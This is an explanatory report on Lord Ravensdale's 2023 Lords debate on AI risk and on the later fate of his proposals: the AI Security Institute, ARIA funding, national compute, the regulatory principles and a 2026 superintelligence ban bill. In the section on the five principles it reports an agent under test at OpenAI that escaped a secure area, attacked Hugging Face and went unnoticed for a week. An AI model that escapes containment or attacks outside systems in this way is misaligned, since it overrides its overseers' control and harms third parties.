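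Lord Ravensdale described research and regulation as two sides of the same coin. Lord Harries, who otherwise praised the speech, replied that they should stay close but are separate functions. Harries had been a member of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, the fertility regulator, where a group of scientists watches for new developments and reports to a committee that considers the legal and ethical consequences. He wanted a central AI body to work similarly.

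The history of Ravensdale's industry supports Harries. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress broke it up in 1974, largely because critics thought its promotion of the industry had compromised its regulation. Ravensdale was right that regulators need people who understand the technology from the inside, but regulators can employ such people without also being responsible for the country's competitive position.

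**More public computing power.** The government hoped to have an exascale computer, which performs a billion billion calculations a second, by 2026. Ravensdale said this would let the British state train one model on the scale of GPT-4, four years after OpenAI had done so. The comparison comes from Blair and Hague, who wanted the machine within a year and ten times as many specialised AI chips as the government planned.

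He also said, mistakenly, that the AI company DeepMind had an annual budget of about £1 billion before Google acquired it. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, when it was a small start-up. Blair and Hague were describing its budget before its "merger" with Google in 2023, when Google combined it with another of its AI teams. The figure is still a fair guide to the cost of advanced research, but the money came from one of the world's richest companies, not from funds an independent British firm had raised.

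**The five principles in law.** In the White Paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology asked existing regulators to apply five principles to AI in their own sectors: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. It chose not to put these into law at first, arguing that rigid requirements could hold back innovation and make it harder to respond to new technology. It expected to require regulators to have "due regard" to the principles later, but only if the voluntary approach proved inadequate. Ravensdale called the White Paper "pretty sensible" but thought AI was moving too fast for this timetable. He wanted the principles in law in the near term, as a minimum, with stronger powers for regulators.

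This would have done more to address biased hiring software than superintelligence. A medical or financial regulator can deal with AI used in medicine or finance, but neither is responsible for a company training a powerful general-purpose model. Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat spokesman, complained that the White Paper left AI development unregulated wherever no regulator existed. Giving the principles legal force would not by itself have filled that gap. Of the four proposals, the research body was the most relevant to the extreme risks Ravensdale had described, but it would have taken years to produce rules.

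He ended by saying that he had described the "bones" of an AI Bill. It would set up the research body, give regulators their initial powers, and provide the funding.

### The replies

Baroness Stowell, a Conservative, spoke next. She chaired the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which had just begun an inquiry into large language models that would look three years ahead. She warned the House not to let "scaremongering about the future" distract it from present opportunities and risks. She was equally wary of the technology companies' optimism, and said it was convenient for them that so few people understood what was going on.

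That is a reasonable period for a committee that has to recommend something specific, but it excludes most of what worried Ravensdale. The debate that afternoon showed little sign of distraction. Members talked about copyright, hospitals, journalism, weapons and jobs, and only Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, gave most of his speech to extinction. Fairfax asked whether anyone would board an aeroplane if its designers gave it a 5% chance of crashing. The question is a good one for people who accept the 5%. He dismissed those who don't as defending their commercial interests. That doesn't answer them, and he had just cited the heads of several AI companies in support of his own view.

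Lord Rees, the astronomer royal and a crossbencher, worried less about a takeover by superintelligence than about dependence on connected networks. If one failed and brought down the electricity grid or the internet, the damage could spread around the world. He thought talk of extinction might be scaremongering, but compared the possible harm from misused or malfunctioning AI to that of a pandemic. His worst case also supports Ravensdale's conclusion that governments should prepare for unlikely disasters, and it would probably have persuaded more of the House because it doesn't require belief in superintelligence.

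Viscount Camrose, the junior minister for AI, replied for the government. He acknowledged the possibility of "super-intelligence putting humanity in danger" and said that such risks were hard to measure. He said new central teams would monitor AI risks, including existential ones. He repeated that the government had earmarked £900 million for computing power in March, a sum Ravensdale had just called too small. He also pointed to £100 million for a new taskforce on advanced models, and to the summit planned for the autumn.

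The minister said the government was "unafraid to take further steps if needed", but he promised no AI Bill and no statutory footing for the principles, and he did not mention ARIA. He took the risk seriously but accepted none of the four proposals. Ministers later did some of what Ravensdale wanted by other means.

### His closing remarks

In his closing remarks as the debate's mover, Ravensdale took up a point from Lord Watson, a Labour peer, who had compared rival countries to players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had held back. Ravensdale asked how countries could find enough common interest to escape the dilemma. His own hope that Britain would gain a competitive advantage shows how hard that is.

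He looked for an answer in the Russell–Einstein Manifesto of 1955, in which Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists and thinkers warned of the danger of nuclear war. He quoted its best-known line, "Remember your humanity, and forget the rest", which Blair and Hague had also used. He said the manifesto had brought scientists and policymakers together to solve the problem. It led to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met from 1957, and which helped prepare the ground for later treaties. But the world's stock of nuclear weapons kept growing until the mid-1980s. The precedent suggests that such talks are worth having but can take decades to slow a race.

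He also told the House that after he and his eight-year-old son had discussed the good and bad sides of AI, the boy said, "We should stop inventing it, Daddy. I think we would be all right". Ravensdale said that people should sometimes listen to the wisdom of children, but after nearly three hours of debate he still wanted Britain to do considerably more AI research. He finished by hoping for an AI Bill in the autumn's King's Speech, where the government announces its legislation for the coming session, "or at least some concrete steps forward".

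## What has he done about AI risk since 2023, and what became of his proposals?

The King's Speech of November 2023 contained no AI Bill. There is little public evidence of Ravensdale's activity on AI risk since then, and the only firm piece is a signature. His proposals have a longer history, but no evidence connects what happened to them with his own speech.

### The ControlAI statement

Ravensdale is listed as a supporter of the *Campaign Statement* by ControlAI, a campaign group that briefs legislators on extinction risk from AI. The four-sentence statement says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called this risk a global priority. It says that specialised systems help science and public services, while superintelligent ones "would compromise national and global security". It asks the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

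The statement goes further than his 2023 speech. In the speech, he argued that governments should prepare for the worst case even if it was unlikely, whereas the statement's claim about security is unqualified. The statement also calls for rules on the most powerful systems, while he had asked for stronger powers for existing regulators. Still, his signature on someone else's text is weaker evidence of his views than a speech, and he may not agree with every word.

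ControlAI does not date the signatures. Its staff began asking parliamentarians to support a statement in September 2024, according to the group's own account, *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*. Copies of its social media posts on Lightnews (2025) show Lord Robathan joining on 7 November 2025 and Lord Goldsmith becoming the 90th supporter four days later. Both names appear at around 90th in the list, so it probably runs in order of signing. Ravensdale is about 32nd, which would mean he signed well before November 2025. This inference rests on only two names, but no more precise evidence has been found.

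By 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 signatories, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the devolved legislatures. lgonza and a co-author reported this count on the Effective Altruism Forum. They belong to a community that works with ControlAI, and they declare the conflict of interest. They estimate that about half the politicians who met ControlAI without already supporting it went on to sign. At that rate, some signatories may have given the subject little thought before a single briefing, though Ravensdale had opened a three-hour debate on it.

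ControlAI also calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, which is not in the statement. Support for the statement is easily mistaken for support for a ban. In January 2026 Lord Clement-Jones told the House that more than 100 parliamentarians backed the group's UK campaign, then immediately listed a ban among its proposals. No source shows Ravensdale supporting one.

Viscount Camrose, who answered for the government in 2023, has signed the same statement. By 2025 he was in opposition, where it is easier to call for a law, and he said in The Guardian's *Scores of UK Parliamentarians Join Call to Regulate Most Powerful AI Systems* (2025) that the time was coming for binding rules on models that pose existential risks.

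### Debates, questions and the superintelligence bill

The Lords held two short debates on AI risk in January 2026. On 8 January Lord Fairfax asked how the government would keep advanced AI controllable, after the head of MI5 warned of autonomous systems that might evade human oversight. On 29 January Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked about an international moratorium on superintelligence. Ravensdale spoke in neither debate, according to the transcripts of both in Parallel Parliament (2026). Several people from the 2023 debate did speak, including Baroness Kidron, Lord Patel, Lord Clement-Jones and Camrose.

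Westminster Brief reports that on the second of those days he spoke in committee on the English Devolution and Community Empowerment Bill and thanked Lord Hunt for supporting his amendment. The two sittings may have overlapped, and speakers in the moratorium debate had only about four minutes each, so his absence from it is weak evidence of how much he cares.

The wider record also shows little sign of work on AI, though it has gaps. Westminster Brief lists 26 sittings for him between 13 May 2025 and 13 April 2026, on subjects from planning law to armoured vehicles. None was about AI, although he may have mentioned it in passing. Parallel Parliament lists 15 written questions from him between September 2024 and October 2025, none of them about AI. His profile there shows him in parliamentary groups on nuclear energy, fusion, engineering and apprenticeships, but not in the group on AI that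 Clement-Jones co-chairs.

These records don't cover most of the period between July 2023 and early 2025, so they could easily be missing a speech on AI from those months. There is also no sign that he has spoken on AI since returning as a life peer in June 2026, but this is weak evidence that he hasn't, because Westminster Brief's last entry for him dates from before he lost his hereditary seat.

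On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence in the UK. ControlAI drafted it, according to *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, a summary by the law firm Pinsent Masons. The bill would ban systems with the capacity to damage national security by displacing or bypassing human authorities. It would also restrict the development of precursors, create criminal offences with possible prison sentences, and require the government to seek a global ban.

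Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, names a few of them, including Lord Goldsmith and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. Ravensdale is not among those named, so it is unclear whether he signed.

The government opposes the bill, whose second reading was set for 13 November. Backbench bills rarely become law without government support. This one started in the Commons, so peers would vote on it only if MPs passed it.

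### The research body

The taskforce that Camrose had described in the debate became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The government put it inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, although Ravensdale had said that an AI research body inside a department would not work. The taskforce already existed when he spoke, so the idea for it did not come from him. Ministers renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, which Clement-Jones thought confused safety with security.

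By January 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models, and ministers told the Lords that companies were using its findings to strengthen their safeguards. It was backing a fund of up to £15 million for research on keeping advanced systems controllable, and coordinating a network of ten countries that work on testing methods. Ministers are not neutral, but members who wanted much tougher policy praised the institute too.

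On this evidence, Ravensdale was too pessimistic. The institute's founders liked to call it a start-up inside government, so they seem to have shared his worry about agility and found another way to address it.

Critics in 2026 were more concerned that the institute lacked legal power, since companies let it test their models voluntarily. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, asked the government to consult on giving the institute a statutory footing and requiring companies to open their models for safety testing. Ravensdale's plan would have created the research body by Act of Parliament, but he had not asked for a power to compel companies to open their models.

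In July 2026 Burnham's new government disbanded the department. Saran (2026), in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*, reported that an urgent question in the Lords had pressed ministers to explain their funding and strategy for AI and science. It is unclear which department, if any, is now responsible for the institute. A Foreign Office answer of 28 September, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes the institute's continuing work with other countries but does not name a parent department. The upheaval is a point in favour of Ravensdale's preference for the ARIA model, because ARIA exists under its own Act and ministers cannot abolish it by rearranging departments.

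ARIA began funding AI safety research without the new remit he had proposed. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024, funds work on mathematical guarantees for AI systems. Roughly, researchers would describe the world and the acceptable limits in a formal model, and an AI system would have to supply a checkable proof that its plan stayed within those limits before it could act. The agency chose the subject itself, as Blair and Hague had wanted, and nobody created a separate "ARIA-AI".

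### Public computing power

Ravensdale had complained that the planned exascale computer was too little, too late. The Conservatives chose Edinburgh as its site in October 2023. In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved the £800 million project, saying that its predecessors had never set the money aside. Ten months later it revived the plan, committing up to £750 million to a national supercomputer in Edinburgh. The delay made the original date of 2026 very hard to meet. Baroness Lloyd, a minister, listed the government's AI investments in January 2026 and included "expanding National Compute", but did not mention an exascale machine.

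She and her colleague Lord Leong said more about other spending. A Sovereign AI Unit has about £500 million for British start-ups, and the government is designating "growth zones" to get data centres built faster. Neither is the same as a computer that public researchers control.

The aim has also changed. Ravensdale judged the government's plans by whether the British state could train a model on the scale of GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Leong told the Lords that the goal was "resilience and strategic advantage, not total self-reliance", and that American companies were the main providers of the most capable models. The government has signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere to keep access to such systems.

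That policy costs less than competing with them and is probably more realistic, but it leaves Britain relying on other people's decisions. Baroness Berger, a Labour peer who also signed the ControlAI statement, made that complaint in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), describing the UK as completely reliant on American and Chinese models.

### The five principles

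The White Paper's five principles are still not in statute, and neither minister mentioned them in the January debates. But the approach behind them has survived, in which existing regulators deal with AI where people use it. The Foreign Office answer in September repeated that policy almost word for word.

Ministers give several reasons for it. AI is a general-purpose technology, and they think each sector's own regulator is best placed to judge the risks there. Much existing law already applies to AI. Data protection and equality law, for instance, cover automated decisions about jobs and credit. Leong added that it would be hard to write one bill that covered everything. He also said that the government needed more evidence before deciding whether to regulate the infrastructure, the data, the models or their uses. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a page by the Christian charity CARE,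 quotes a science department spokesperson as saying that "AI is already regulated in the UK".

These reasons are good ones for a hiring tool or a medical device, but they are much weaker for the risks Ravensdale raised, because a dangerous system could do harm before anybody uses it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent it was testing had escaped a secure area and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Ahmed recounts that the agent was reportedly loose for a week before OpenAI noticed. The agent was still being tested, so regulation at the point of use would have come too late.

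Clement-Jones had raised the objection with Leong six months earlier, asking whether the policy gave a "free pass" to developers of general AI. Leong replied that the government was still working out at which level to regulate.

Even for ordinary uses, regulation depends heavily on regulators' capacity. Lord Stevenson, a Labour peer, doubted that Ofcom, the communications regulator, could cope with its present duties, let alone take on superintelligence. The forum where Ofcom and three other regulators coordinate their digital work has no statutory powers. Baroness Lloyd replied that Ofcom had recruited specialists and was getting more resources. The stronger powers Ravensdale wanted might have helped, but a legal duty to consider five principles would not have provided the staff.

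### An AI Bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised a narrower law than Ravensdale had outlined, with binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", according to *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird. In the King's Speech that July, the government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Eighteen months later, Clement-Jones told the Lords that there had been neither a consultation nor a draft. The Conservative Lord Colgrain complained that the delay was also bad for business, since companies had to prepare for rules that had not appeared.

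Burnham has given the subject more prominence. *UK lawmakers urge Andy Burnham to ban superintelligent AI* (BriefTea) reports that his minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, attends cabinet, and that the government rejects Sobel's bill but is considering other measures. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

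On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" and could soon improve itself without human direction. He called on countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Self, *Burnham*, 2026). The prime minister was now blunter about the danger than Ravensdale had been in 2023, but his government had still not introduced an AI Bill.
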